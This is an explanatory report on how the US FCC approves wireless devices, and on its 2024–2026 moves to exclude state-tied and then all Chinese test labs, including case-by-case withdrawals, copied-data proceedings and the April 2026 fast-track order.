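# The US ban on Chinese laboratories testing electronics for the American market

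## How electronics are approved for sale in the United States, and why most are tested in China

On 29 October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates devices emitting radio-frequency energy, voted unanimously to bar laboratories in China from its approval process for wireless devices. From December 2028 it will not accept tests from labs in China or any other country without a reciprocal testing agreement with the United States. Labs in China tested more than 82% of the new devices approved in 2025, according to agency data cited in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026).

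### What needs approval

Nearly every electronic device gives off some radio energy, on purpose or as a by-product, that can interfere with other people's signals. Section 302 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC make reasonable regulations to limit this interference. It also bars anyone from making, importing, selling or shipping a device that doesn't comply with them. The FCC applies these rules through equipment authorization, the approval a device needs before anyone imports or markets it in the United States.

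Over the years the FCC has added other requirements to the same process. Mobile phones must work with hearing aids. Devices that people carry or wear must stay within limits on radiation exposure. Since 2022 the FCC has also refused approval to equipment on its Covered List of equipment and services judged an unacceptable risk to national security.

There are two routes to approval. Certification is the stricter one, and it applies to most devices designed to transmit radio signals, such as phones, Wi-Fi routers and wireless earbuds. It requires a test report from an FCC-recognised lab and a grant from a private certification body. The lighter route, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), mostly covers equipment that emits radio energy only as a side effect, such as computer monitors. The supplier itself declares that the product complies, and it may use any lab.

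SDoC products do not have to go through a recognised lab, as a footnote in the FCC's April order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), makes clear. The FCC's publicity sometimes blurs this. In a release about a lab in the Chinese city of Dongguan, the FCC stated that any electronic device must go through a recognised lab before sale. The FCC considered ending the SDoC exemption but kept it, so recognition of labs, which the October vote concerns, matters only for certification. In a July 2026 release, the FCC proposed closer oversight of the SDoC route.

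### A pair of earbuds, from prototype to shop

Suppose a company designs a pair of Bluetooth earbuds and hires a factory in Shenzhen to build them. Once a prototype works, the company sends samples to a test lab, usually with software that holds the radio at full power on one channel. Engineers put an earbud in a shielded chamber and measure how strongly it transmits, how much of the spectrum its signal occupies and how much energy leaks outside the band that Bluetooth uses. Because the earbuds sit against the head, the company must also show that they meet the limits on radio-frequency exposure.

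The engineers follow two American National Standards Institute standards, C63.10 for deliberate transmissions and C63.4 for stray noise from a device's circuits. The test chamber must also qualify, but the older version of C63.4 had no test of a chamber's accuracy above 1 GHz, the range that includes Bluetooth, at about 2.4 GHz. Chambers that were good enough below 1 GHz automatically qualified up to 40 GHz. The FCC closed this gap in an order adopted in December 2014 and published as *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2015).

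These measurements don't show whether the earbuds' software is secure. An engineer can complete all of them without discovering a firmware flaw that lets a stranger listen in. In the April 2026 order, the FCC described the labs' job as gathering radio measurements and writing reports that show compliance with its technical rules. It said this work addresses interference, efficient use of spectrum, hearing-aid compatibility and radiation exposure. Cybersecurity labels for connected devices are part of a separate FCC proceeding. Certification does include a security check, but it mainly examines where equipment comes from, to catch anything on the Covered List. The certification body is mainly responsible for that check, although the FCC wrote in its original proposal on labs, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2024), that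 labs must also help keep prohibited equipment out.

The lab writes a test report. The company then applies to a telecommunications certification body (TCB) of its choice, a private organisation that grants certification on the FCC's behalf. The application includes the test report and a signed statement that everything in the application is true. The TCB's reviewers check the report against the rules and either grant or dismiss the application. If they grant it, the file goes into a public FCC database, except for anything the FCC treats as confidential. The TCB can still withdraw the grant within 30 days.

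These reviewers work largely from documents, so they rely heavily on the test report being honest. The Dongguan lab, SLG-CPC Test Laboratory, admitted to the FCC that it had submitted many reports containing data copied from other reports. The FCC began proceedings to withdraw the lab's recognition.

The TCB must also consult FCC staff before approving a product whose technology is so new that engineers have not settled how to test it. The FCC calls this pre-approval guidance (PAG) and keeps a list of the equipment that requires it. Staff examine the test results, ask questions and may request a sample. In its April 2026 order, the FCC put the usual wait at two to six weeks in one passage and at up to several months in another. The order also created a faster queue for devices tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements. Ordinary Bluetooth earbuds would not normally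 need PAG.

Each TCB must later test a sample of the products it has certified, and FCC guidance sets the rate at 5% or more. The TCB can ask the earbud company for a pair or for a voucher to get one in the marketplace. The voucher makes it harder for the company to supply a specially prepared pair. If the pair fails, the TCB must tell the company and the FCC immediately and report within 30 days on what the company did about it. In 2014 the FCC wrote that the vast majority of devices had complied in this sampling, and that most failures it had investigated came from changes made after approval, such as to the manufacturing process.

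### Who vouches for the labs

An accreditation body, rather than the FCC, sends assessors to check each lab's competence against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It repeats the assessment at least every two years. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology then decides whether to recognise the lab. Telecommunication Certification Bodies (TCBs) go through a similar process under a related standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation bodies judge technical competence and do not consider national security.

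Labs outside the United States normally qualify to test for the American market through a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), in which two governments agree to accept each other's test results or, in a fuller version, each other's product approvals. An MRA doesn't change either side's technical rules. A German lab testing for the American market still applies American limits, but the FCC accepts the German authorities' judgment that the lab is competent.

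The FCC takes part in eight MRAs. Four are with single countries (Japan, Israel, Mexico and the United Kingdom) and four are with groups: the European Union, the European Free Trade Association, the telecommunications committee of the Organization of American States, and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). Although China belongs to APEC, the FCC counts it among the countries without an MRA.

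Chinese labs qualified under FCC rules for countries that have no mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with the United States. A lab in such a country can qualify if it is accredited by a body that the FCC has approved for that country. Three bodies have this approval, all of them American, and all three may accredit labs in China: the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), the ANSI National Accreditation Board and the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), which is a US government programme. By April 2026 the FCC had recognised hundreds of labs in non-MRA countries, but it conceded that its rules were ambiguous about whether it should have. One section requires a foreign lab to name the MRA under which it qualifies, while another provides for labs in countries that have none.

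Telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs) may operate only in the United States or in a country that has a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) with it. In the April 2026 order, the FCC counted 39 TCBs, with 23 in the United States and 16 in Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore and Sweden. It also counted 603 recognised test labs. A lab in Shenzhen may therefore do all the measuring on a pair of earbuds, but a TCB elsewhere must issue the grant.

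### How the testing moved to China

In 1998 the FCC decided to let private organizations, called telecommunication certification bodies (TCBs), approve equipment. It wanted products to reach the market sooner and its staff to spend less time on applications and more on enforcement. Private approval also made the new mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) workable, since partner countries could now put forward their own certification bodies. By 2014 TCBs were handling more than 98% of certifications, and the FCC gave them the rest in an order that December.

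The FCC required even less of the labs that tested the products. Mike Violette, president of the US testing company Washington Laboratories, described the arrangement in the In Compliance Magazine article *The Effect of the FCC's New Rules on Testing Laboratories*. A lab anywhere in the world could send the FCC a description of its site, photographs, a list of its equipment and data on the site's performance, and the FCC then added the lab to a public list and accepted its results. Several hundred labs in countries without an MRA, including China, worked on this basis.

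Electronics manufacturing was moving to China in the same years, and there are practical reasons to test near the factory. A product that fails usually needs a changed antenna or more shielding, then a new prototype and another test, and a nearby lab saves a shipment each time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argued to the FCC that state subsidies, state-backed mergers and selective enforcement tilt the market towards Chinese labs, and that quicker turnaround for Chinese firms then pushes foreign companies to move production to China as well. These explanations can both be true, but subsidies are not needed to explain why labs grew up beside factories when the FCC accepted reports from almost anywhere.

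The FCC now tells this history differently. The FCC, in a release of 8 April 2026, stated that for decades it had allowed testing only in the United States and in MRA countries, until the Obama administration gave up that principle in 2015. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, blamed the change for the amount of testing that now takes place in countries without reciprocal agreements. (Brendan Carr is the FCC's chairman.)

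That account is hard to reconcile with the FCC's own 2014 order, which describes the list of unaccredited labs and then abolishes it. The earliest of the eight MRAs dates from May 1998, so a rule that depended on them could have been in force for 17 years at most. Certification, unlike testing, has stayed within the MRA countries. The FCC's account is more defensible if it means *accredited* labs, because a foreign lab's accreditation formerly had to rest on an MRA or on an arrangement between accreditors that the FCC had accepted. But many products could go to a listed, unaccredited lab instead, and that did not require reciprocity.

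The 2014 order required accreditation of every lab involved in certification. This at first seemed to exclude labs in China, because the order allowed for recognising accredited labs in non-MRA countries but, as Violette pointed out, supplied no procedure for doing it. A slight majority of comments to the FCC had opposed letting such labs qualify at all. Violette expected industry to press for a solution, and Motorola Solutions and the Telecommunications Industry Association petitioned for a clearer process. The FCC granted their petitions in part. On 23 March 2017 it accepted A2LA and NVLAP as accreditors for non-MRA countries, as Violette reported in In Compliance Magazine's *The FCC's Other Shoe Hits the Floor*. The old list closed that July.

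The change that Carr dates to 2015 raised the technical standards Chinese labs had to meet, but also gave them a secure place in the system. It may well have helped them grow, but Carr gave no figure for China's share before 2015, so it is impossible to tell how much.

### What the percentages count

In 2024, labs in the United States tested 3.6% of the devices that received an FCC ID, the number that identifies a certified product, and labs in MRA countries tested another 12.5%, according to comments from the testing company Sporton that the FCC cited in its April 2026 order. That leaves about 84% tested by labs in all non-MRA countries combined.

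The 75% figure has been used less consistently. In May 2025 Shepardson reported for Reuters that, according to the FCC, labs in China tested about 75% of all electronics. Broadband Breakfast's *Don't Ban Test Labs in China, Tech Industry Says* gave the same estimate as a share of newly certified devices. By April 2026 the FCC was using "more than 75%" for the share of testing done in all countries that had not committed to reciprocity. Tom's Hardware's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from certifying electronics* still applied the figure to China alone. None of these versions specifies the year the figure covers.

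The 82% figure is more definite, as it is the share of devices newly approved in calendar year 2025 that were tested by labs in China. ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) gives Carr's figure for the United States in the same year as about 4%, while Chi's *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (2026) gives it as less than 4%. Reuters' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) describes the 82% as a share of "electronics", which is too broad if the figure covers only certified devices, since SDoC products don't need a recognised lab. The figure also counts approvals rather than sales, so a phone that sells tens of millions of units counts the same as a gadget that sells a few hundred.

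The other numbers suggest that China's share was steadier than a comparison of 75% and 82% implies, and that it did not gain seven points in a year. If China had 82% in 2025 and the United States 4%, the rest of the world had about 14%. MRA countries alone had 12.5% the year before. Unless their share fell sharply, labs in India, Thailand and the other non-MRA countries can have had only a point or two, and China must already have been above 80% in 2024. This is only a rough check because it mixes Sporton's figures with the FCC's, but the 75% looks more like a cautious round number than a real starting point.

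China's lead seems to be smaller for the newest technology. The FCC counted roughly 3,369 PAG applications in 2025, though elsewhere the same order gives 1,202 PAG "items" without explaining the difference. Of the 3,369 applications, 579 came through labs and TCBs in the United States, and another 1,442 appear to have come through labs in other reciprocal countries. The order describes the 1,442 as labs, which cannot be right because the FCC recognises only 603 labs in all. If they are applications, about 60% of the total involved labs in the United States or a reciprocal country, compared with about 16% of all devices certified in 2024.

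## 2024 to early 2026: excluding labs tied to the Chinese state

The FCC excluded labs tied to the Chinese state before it excluded labs for being in China. It began with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The FCC refused to approve Huawei equipment because it was on the Covered List, yet it had recognised a Huawei lab to test products for the American market. When that recognition came up for renewal, FCC staff wrote to the lab on 22 April 2024 and asked it to show why they should renew its recognition.

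### The proposal of May 2024

A month later, on 23 May, the FCC adopted the proposal that led to the later rules. The FCC reasoned that a lab belonging to a company on the Covered List could undermine the ban on that company's equipment. Labs and TCBs also hold sensitive commercial information about the equipment they handle.

Under the firm part of the proposal, the FCC would stop recognising only those labs and TCBs that a Covered List company controlled, or in which it held 10% or more, directly or through other companies. Every lab and TCB would have to report any holding of 5% or more. Before adopting final rules, the FCC told its Office of Engineering and Technology to suspend the clearest cases, which were labs and TCBs that Covered List companies owned or controlled.

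The FCC also asked, without committing itself, whether to exclude labs tied to companies on other agencies' lists or to "foreign adversaries", the governments that the US Commerce Department has found to act against American national security. This question turned out to matter more than the definite proposal, because the FCC later relied on China's status as a foreign adversary, rather than the Covered List, to remove state-owned Chinese labs.

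The effort had support from both parties. Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democrat, chaired the FCC in May 2024. Carr, a Republican who was then a commissioner, had become chairman by the final vote. The commissioners approved the 2025 order 4–0, according to Communications Daily's *Costs of 'Bad Labs' Rules Should Be Minimal, FCC Says* (2025).

### What the 2025 order bans

The FCC adopted the order on 22 May 2025. Rather than investigate for itself which owners were dangerous, it borrowed the findings of other parts of the government. A "prohibited entity" is anyone on one of these lists:

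| List | Source | Who is on it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered List | FCC | Companies whose equipment or services pose an unacceptable national security risk |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Foreign organisations and people that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology |
| Military End-User List | Commerce Department | Foreign parties that might divert goods to military use |
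| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List | Department of Homeland Security | Organisations linked to forced labour in Xinjiang |
| Section 5949 list | Defence act for 2023 | The Chinese chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| 1260H list | Defense Department | "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States |
| NS-CMIC list | Treasury Department | Companies linked to China's military-industrial complex |
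| Foreign adversaries | Commerce Department | Foreign governments, including China's, with Hong Kong and Macau |

The last row has the broadest effect because it covers shareholders the FCC has traced to the Chinese government, even if no list names them.

The rules exclude a lab if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that a prohibited entity directly or indirectly holds 10% or more of the lab's equity, votes or stock. The second is that a prohibited entity has the power to decide important matters for the lab, even if it has never used that power. The third is that the lab acts on a prohibited entity's orders or depends on one for all or most of its direction or funding, including through a place in a government hierarchy.

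The same criteria apply to TCBs and to accreditation bodies, which the FCC had left out of its 2024 proposal. They also apply to the SDoC route, where a supplier can still use a lab without FCC recognition, but not one that a prohibited entity owns or directs.

To enforce this, the FCC required every recognised body to certify, within 30 days of the rules taking effect, that no prohibited entity owned or directed it. Within 90 days, each body also had to report every holding of 5% or more, whoever the holder was. This threshold is below the ownership limit, so FCC staff can see which shareholders are close to it. A body that fails to file or files false information loses its recognition for that reason alone.

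The FCC counted 706 bodies that the rules would affect and put the total cost at no more than $800,000 a year. That averages a little over $1,100 each, which would cover some paperwork but not the cost of moving any testing. Communications Daily reported that the cost analysis was the only major change between the draft and the final order.

The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, published the order on 7 August, and the ban took effect a month later. Many of the new requirements first needed review by the White House budget office, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Bans Bad Labs Connected to Foreign Adversaries*.

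### A lab with a 12% state shareholder

Suppose the founder of a lab in Shenzhen runs it and holds 88% of its shares. A company owned by a Chinese ministry holds the other 12%, has no seat on the lab's board and appears on none of the lists.

The FCC traces the ownership from the company to the ministry to the Chinese government, which is a foreign adversary, so the government indirectly holds 12% of the lab. That is above the 10% threshold, so the lab fails despite the founder's 88% stake and the empty board seat. The lab also can't truthfully sign the certification.

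If the state company sells a third of its shares, it keeps 8%. The lab passes the first test but must still report the holding, because it is above 5%. The FCC can still apply the other two tests, which concern control. A right to veto the lab's budget or choose its director might be enough to exclude it. At 4%, the lab would not have to report the holding, but the tests of control would still apply.

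### Private labs in China keep their recognition

The 2025 order did not apply to labs in China that had no state shareholder and took no orders from the state. The FCC had described the danger as untrustworthy owners, and its ban applied "regardless of the location" of a lab, so even a lab in Germany could be excluded if it had a Chinese state shareholder. To exclude labs by location, the FCC would have had to argue that any lab working under Chinese law is a risk, whoever owns it.

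The FCC asked for comment on whether to extend the ban to anyone subject to a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which would cover practically every lab in China. As an alternative, it suggested a presumption against a wider class of organizations than those on the government lists it already used. It also asked whether to add more lists and how to get more testing done in the United States and allied countries. In April 2026, the FCC proposed excluding labs by location and based the rule on reciprocity.

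### From seven labs to 24

Enforcement began on 8 September 2025, within a week of the rules taking effect. The FCC (2025) named eleven labs that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled, and sent notices to seven. The recognition of the other four had already expired. Two of those had never asked for renewal, and the FCC refused to renew the other two that day.

Later that month the FCC turned down four more applicants, bringing the total to 15. The four were CCIC-CSA International Certification, the Industrial Internet Innovation Center in Shanghai, the State Radio Monitoring Center and a reliability lab of New H3C Technologies, according to EMC Directory's *FCC Continues Deauthorization of Testing Laboratories Having Ties with Foreign Adversaries*.

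Five of the seven labs that had received notices asked the FCC to reconsider, as Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025) reported. None of the five is known to have succeeded. The seven cases went as follows:

| Lab | Tie to the Chinese state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication Technology Labs, Beijing | Wholly state-owned | Withdrawn 12 February 2026 |
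| Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications | Wholly state-owned | Withdrawn 12 February 2026 |
| CVC Testing Technology | Wholly state-owned | Withdrawn 12 February 2026 |
| TÜV Rheinland/CCIC, Ningbo | 49% state-owned | Withdrawn 12 February 2026 |
| CVC Testing Technology, Shenzhen | Subsidiary of a state-owned group | Withdrawn 25 February 2026 |
| CQC Internet of Vehicles Technical Service | State-controlled, according to the FCC | Withdrawn 27 March 2026 |
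| UL-CCIC, Suzhou | 50% state-owned | Proceeding still open in February 2026 |

The FCC had already counted the labs in the February cases among the 15. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* described four withdrawals and two further proceedings, against UL-CCIC and CQC. All six labs were among the original seven.

On 8 April 2026 the FCC said it had "taken action" to withdraw or deny recognition of 23 labs, eight more than in September. That wording could include unfinished cases. The list of the 23 also names one lab, KSIGN, twice, so the number of different labs may be 22.

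The figure was still 23 in June. On 13 November the FCC withdrew recognition from another lab, SGS-CSTC in Shenzhen, according to *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026), bringing the total to at least 24 by the FCC's way of counting. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* puts the number of barred labs at "several dozen", which doesn't match the agency's own figures.

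The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which relies on outside labs to test children's products, also took action against Chinese labs in January 2026.

Two dozen is a small number beside the 603 labs that the FCC still recognised in April 2026, but some labs had handled far more work than others. Telecommunication Technology Labs, which belongs to a research institute under China's industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had contributed to thousands of certifications since 2007, including some for Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2025). CVC's lab in Shenzhen had contributed to about ten. The 2007 date also seems to conflict with the FCC's claim that it allowed no testing in countries like China before 2015.

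### How a withdrawal works

A lab gets two chances to defend itself. The FCC first sends a notice with its tentative findings, and the lab has at least 30 days to argue that there should be no case. If FCC staff are not persuaded, they open a formal proceeding, and the lab has another 35 days to respond. A final order takes effect the day the FCC releases it. From then on, the FCC rejects any new measurements by the lab, but not earlier ones.

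The FCC can act faster against a lab that is applying for recognition or renewal, because it can refuse by letter, as it did with the four applicants in late September 2025.

For the second reply in the SGS-CSTC case, the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) required a chart of every owner with a stake of 5% or more, the company's governance documents, and the career histories of its directors and senior managers, including any work for the Chinese government or the Communist Party. The lab also had to supply English translations and sworn statements, and to explain its obligations under Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, as they related to its testing. A private lab in the same city would have to give much the same answer about its legal obligations, so the FCC was already looking beyond ownership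 with that question.

CVC's Shenzhen lab asked the FCC for 30 more days to prepare its answer. It had found the paperwork too much to complete in the time allowed, and said it could not access the agency's website during the lapse in federal funding that closed most of the FCC from 1 October to 12 November 2025. On 11 February 2026, FCC staff gave the lab until 18 February, but it filed nothing further. The FCC then withdrew its recognition of the lab, noting in the *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) that the lab had described itself as affiliated with a state-owned holding company.

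Labs wholly owned by the Chinese state had few grounds to contest their exclusion. Telecommunication Technology Labs objected to the policy and described its long record of international testing, but it conceded that the state owned 100% of it, which the FCC treated as decisive.

### Joint ventures with Western firms

The harder cases were labs that a Western testing company ran with a Chinese state-owned partner. In two of the original seven, the partner was the China Certification & Inspection Group (CCIC), which answers to the Chinese government body that oversees state-owned companies.

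CCIC and UL, the American testing company whose mark appears on many household appliances, each own half of UL-CCIC, a lab in Suzhou. CCIC's 50% stake is five times the limit, but in its *Notice of Intent to Begin Proceedings to Withdraw Recognition* (2025) the FCC based its case on control, arguing that China had at least "negative control" of the lab, meaning that it could block decisions even if it could not force them through. The FCC also cited UL's prospectus, in which the company had warned investors that the Chinese government might intervene in the joint venture's business.

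The lab in Ningbo objected more strongly. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, owned a majority of it, and CCIC owned 49%. In response to the first notice, the lab said that TÜV Rheinland controlled it. In the second round, it asked for an exception to the 10% rule for cases in which the state shareholder "does not and cannot exercise any actual control". It pointed to a clean testing record and asked the FCC to identify the specific security risks that remained so that it could address them.

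The FCC rejected all of this in its *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026). It said that the commissioners had already weighed the policy when they set the limit at 10%. It then cited the lab's articles of association to argue that CCIC did have influence, since CCIC appointed two of the five directors, the vice-chairman and one of the two vice-general managers. The lab had said that only exceptional matters, such as insolvency, needed a unanimous board, but the articles also required unanimity for setting up the lab's internal management and defining its managers' powers. The FCC had the stronger argument on this point. However, it did not accuse the lab of any bad tests or name the specific risks that the lab had asked about.

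SGS-CSTC in Shenzhen is the closest real case to the lab with a 12% state shareholder, and the best test of whether the limit makes sense. SGS, a Swiss testing company, holds 85% through its Hong Kong subsidiary. CSTC, a company under China's national standards institute, holds the other 15%. The lab's defence, *Response of SGS-CSTC Standards Technical Services Co., Ltd. (Shenzhen)* (2026), states that SGS appoints seven of the ten directors and that ordinary decisions need only a simple majority. SGS also chooses the general manager, who runs the lab. The state company names the chairman, but he may not enter the lab or see its test data.

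SGS Shenzhen based its legal argument on earlier FCC cases, mostly about who really controls a company that holds a radio licence. In those cases the FCC had looked at all the circumstances, including who runs the business from day to day, who hires and fires, who pays the bills and who takes the profits. A minority shareholder with a veto over a few major decisions did not count as in control. The lab asked the FCC to judge it in the same way, and to treat the 10% limit as a proxy for influence that did not exist in this case. It added that in the earlier withdrawals the state had owned 49% or more.

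That is a reasonable objection to the rule, but it is a weak defence because the 2025 order joins its three tests with "or", so passing the control test doesn't help a lab that fails the ownership test. FCC staff answered that 15% was over the limit, and withdrew recognition six months after the first notice. With a fixed limit, staff don't have to work out who really runs each lab, but they also exclude labs in which the state may have little influence.

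The lab's remaining option was to change its shareholders. When the FCC opened the formal proceeding in July, it wrote that the lab's reply did not show that the lab had "achieved compliance" with the rules. This suggests that a lab might keep its recognition by buying out the state shareholder in time.

### Copied test data

In June 2026, the FCC opened a case against SLG-CPC, the Dongguan lab that copied data from one report to another, but did not accuse the lab of any tie to the Chinese state.

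The FCC had recognised SLG-CPC in 2021, and the lab had since supplied reports for about 300 applications. On 27 March 2026 FCC staff asked it to explain several groups of matching reports. The lab did not dispute the finding, and it volunteered 21 more products with identical reports. It blamed its staff's "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures". The FCC issued its *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) on 9 June.

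FCC documents differ on how much the lab admitted. In a press release, *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026), the FCC said the lab had conceded submitting "falsified reports". In the order, it said only that the lab had not disputed the findings, and it called the reports "incorrect or falsified". The lab's account is as consistent with careless copying as with fraud. The difference may not matter for the FCC's purposes, because the legal standard for wilful conduct includes "careless disregard" of the rules. The finding that the lab acted wilfully was still tentative.

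The release refers to 33 separate FCC IDs. Three of them appear twice in the FCC's list, so it contains 30 different products.

The ownership cases concern who might influence a lab, even if its work is faultless. In the Dongguan case the work itself was at fault, which would have been just as serious in a US lab. Without measurements, nobody knows whether a product causes interference. The ownership test would not have caught the faulty work because it does not cover a lab's results.

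On 21 July the FCC opened a case similar to SLG-CPC's against Shenzhen STS Test Services, a much larger lab associated with about 4,100 applications. In one group, a 4G smartphone, a Bluetooth tool for diagnosing car faults and another car diagnostic system all had the same data, according to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026). The lab said that its engineers had reused a report template without replacing the attached data, and that its reviewers had missed this because of a growing workload.

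FCC staff identified at least 40 suspect reports from STS, about 1% of the lab's applications, compared with roughly 10% at SLG-CPC. These figures include only the copies found so far. A2LA had accredited both labs.

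## April 2026: a faster route for trusted labs and a proposal to exclude the rest

On 30 April 2026 the FCC's three commissioners approved a document on private labs that the agency's ownership rules had not covered. In the first part, the April 2026 order, they adopted rules that favour Trusted Test Labs, which are those in the United States or a reciprocal economy. In the second, they proposed to stop recognising labs anywhere else and asked for comments.

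Only the first part changed the law. The FCC published it in the Federal Register on 15 May as a final rule, and most of it took effect on 15 June 2026. The FCC published the other part separately as a proposed rule, with comments due by 15 June and replies by 14 July. A private lab in Shenzhen could still test products for the American market on the day the order took effect.

### Reports of a ban

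Several outlets reported the proposed exclusion as final. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Adopts Rules Prohibiting the Use of Testing Labs in Non-MRA Countries* described it as approved and gave 1 June as the date for the new rules. TechRadar's *Federal regulator to ban all Chinese labs from vetting US-bound devices* and SC Media's *FCC votes to ban Chinese and Hong Kong testing labs*, which relied on TechRadar, both treated the vote as a ban. *FCC Moves to Ban Testing Labs in Countries Without Reciprocal Agreements* (2026), a customer notice from the testing company Bureau Veritas, did the same. Tom's Hardware announced a ban in its headline but correctly described a proposal in the text. CE Pro's *The FCC is Banning Chinese Labs for Testing* (2026) also announced a ban in its headline but mentioned the comment period in the subheading.

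In April 2026 the FCC proposed excluding labs by location but did not adopt the exclusion. In paragraph 59 of the document, it wrote that it was "not adopting further MRA vs non-MRA restrictions" at that time, and the text that would exclude labs by location appears only in an appendix of proposed rules. The press release from the FCC (2026) accurately used the heading "FCC Looks to Prohibit". RTHK's *Sino-US ties set for new test as labs ban looms* (2026) also correctly described the exclusion as a proposal. So did CAICT's *United States*, which separated the adopted part of the document from the proposed part and gave a starting date for the adopted part. CAICT is a Chinese state institute whose own lab had lost its recognition in February.

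The order requires labs to report only the number of their foreign staff and where they work. In Compliance Magazine made a second mistake when it reported that labs must also give their names. The mistake may have come from the FCC's own fact sheet of 9 April, which mentioned "a list of their foreign employees".

### Two queues and two lists

The main rule adopted concerns PAG, the extra staff review for devices whose test methods are not yet settled. The FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Best Practices to Implement the Fast-Track Priority Review* (2026) lists push-to-talk radios, portable transmitters above 6 GHz, and devices that retune their antennas or change their power while transmitting as devices that need this review. An ordinary modern smartphone can fall into several of these categories. The TCB first finishes its own review, then sends the relevant parts of the application to the FCC's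 Office of Engineering and Technology (OET).

The order puts applications from Trusted Test Labs in a separate, shorter queue, and these labs will have their own PAG list with fewer categories. The shorter list could help them much more than the shorter queue. FCC staff still examine the tests for applications in the queue, only sooner, but a TCB can approve a device without FCC review once its category comes off the list.

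The commissioners left OET to decide which categories to remove. On 21 May, OET asked the public which ones it should remove and what to do when several labs had tested parts of the same device. It accepted replies until 6 July, so for the first three weeks the rule was in force, OET was still collecting advice on how to apply it.

In *Best Practices to Implement the Fast-Track Priority Review Process* (2026), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the trade body that runs the CES electronics show, asked OET to end PAG review for Trusted Test Labs wherever the rules and test methods are well established. Failing that, CTA wanted a lab that had won approval once in a category to be exempt from further review in that category unless something new came up. It also named five categories to drop from PAG review, including antenna tuning and unlicensed devices in the 6 GHz band, which newer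 Wi-Fi uses. And it wanted TCBs to be able to issue conditional grants during a government shutdown, when PAG applications otherwise stop.

CTA has a good case where a technology has matured but is still on the list. But that would be a reason to drop the category for every lab. If engineers have not agreed how to measure something, a lab in Texas has the same problem as a lab in Shenzhen. The FCC justified treating labs differently mainly by the risk that a lab might leak a new design, and by its power to compel answers from American labs. Those are reasons to steer secret prototypes towards certain labs, but they don't explain why staff should look less closely at an unsettled measurement from those labs.

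### The other adopted measures

Labs and TCBs must now report how many people do their testing or certification work, and where, when they seek or renew recognition. The accreditation body A2LA had supported this because a lab's employees may work remotely from another country. The FCC wants business addresses, and will ask for personal details only if it is investigating whether a disclosure is true.

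China's market regulator objected that the measures broke the non-discrimination rules in the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The FCC answered that those rules do not apply to requirements for accrediting testing bodies. Its supporting footnote is weak because it quotes Article 2.1 in the wording of the 1979 code that preceded the current agreement, and does not quote Article 5.1.1, which the regulator had also cited.

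In the order, the commissioners mostly told OET to write new procedures for checking products already on sale. One problem is the existing 5% sampling rate, because a TCB doesn't know in December how many grants it will have issued by the end of the year and so can't be sure it has tested enough samples. The commissioners also told OET to publish significant failures and to give TCBs a way to report companies that refuse to supply samples.

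OET published its questions on 20 May in the FCC's *OET Seeks Comment on Revisions to Post-Market Surveillance Procedures* (2026), which disclosed that most products in these checks go back to the lab that tested them for certification. A lab that copied its data the first time could therefore be checking its own work. OET asked whether a different lab should do some of the tests, and whether engineers should test some products as they come out of the box instead of relying on the manufacturer's test mode. It also suggested concentrating the checks on devices whose power is closest to the legal limit.

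The FCC also told OET to set up a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations. The Justice Department's National Security Division had suggested this, since a company may not want to accuse a lab or TCB it does business with. TCBs had complained about checking names against lists kept by several agencies, so the FCC told OET to combine the lists of prohibited entities into one, in machine-readable form "to the extent feasible given limited resources".

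The FCC also changed a reporting deadline at the request of Garmin, the maker of navigation devices. Labs and TCBs must report a new 5% shareholder within 30 days, but a public company may not know straight away who has bought its shares. Under the change, the 30 days run from when a US public company actually knows about the shareholder. This change did not take effect with the rest on 15 June, and the FCC set no date for it.

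The "stronger enforcement" in the order mostly restates powers the FCC already had. An applicant can break the rules by making a false statement without a reasonable basis, even if it did not mean to deceive. Labs that submit false results may break the same rule. The commissioners declined for now to stop TCBs from reviewing tests done by a lab with the same owner.

### The $770,000 benefit

The FCC estimated that the order would save applicants about $770,000 a year and cost labs and TCBs about $16,000. The FCC started with the 579 PAG applications that came through American labs and TCBs in 2025 and assumed that the faster route would help 10% of them, or 57 after rounding down. Each would save 32 hours of an engineer's time. The FCC valued an hour at $120, double the average wage, to allow for benefits and overheads. That comes to $3,840 per application, or about $219,000 a year for all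 57.

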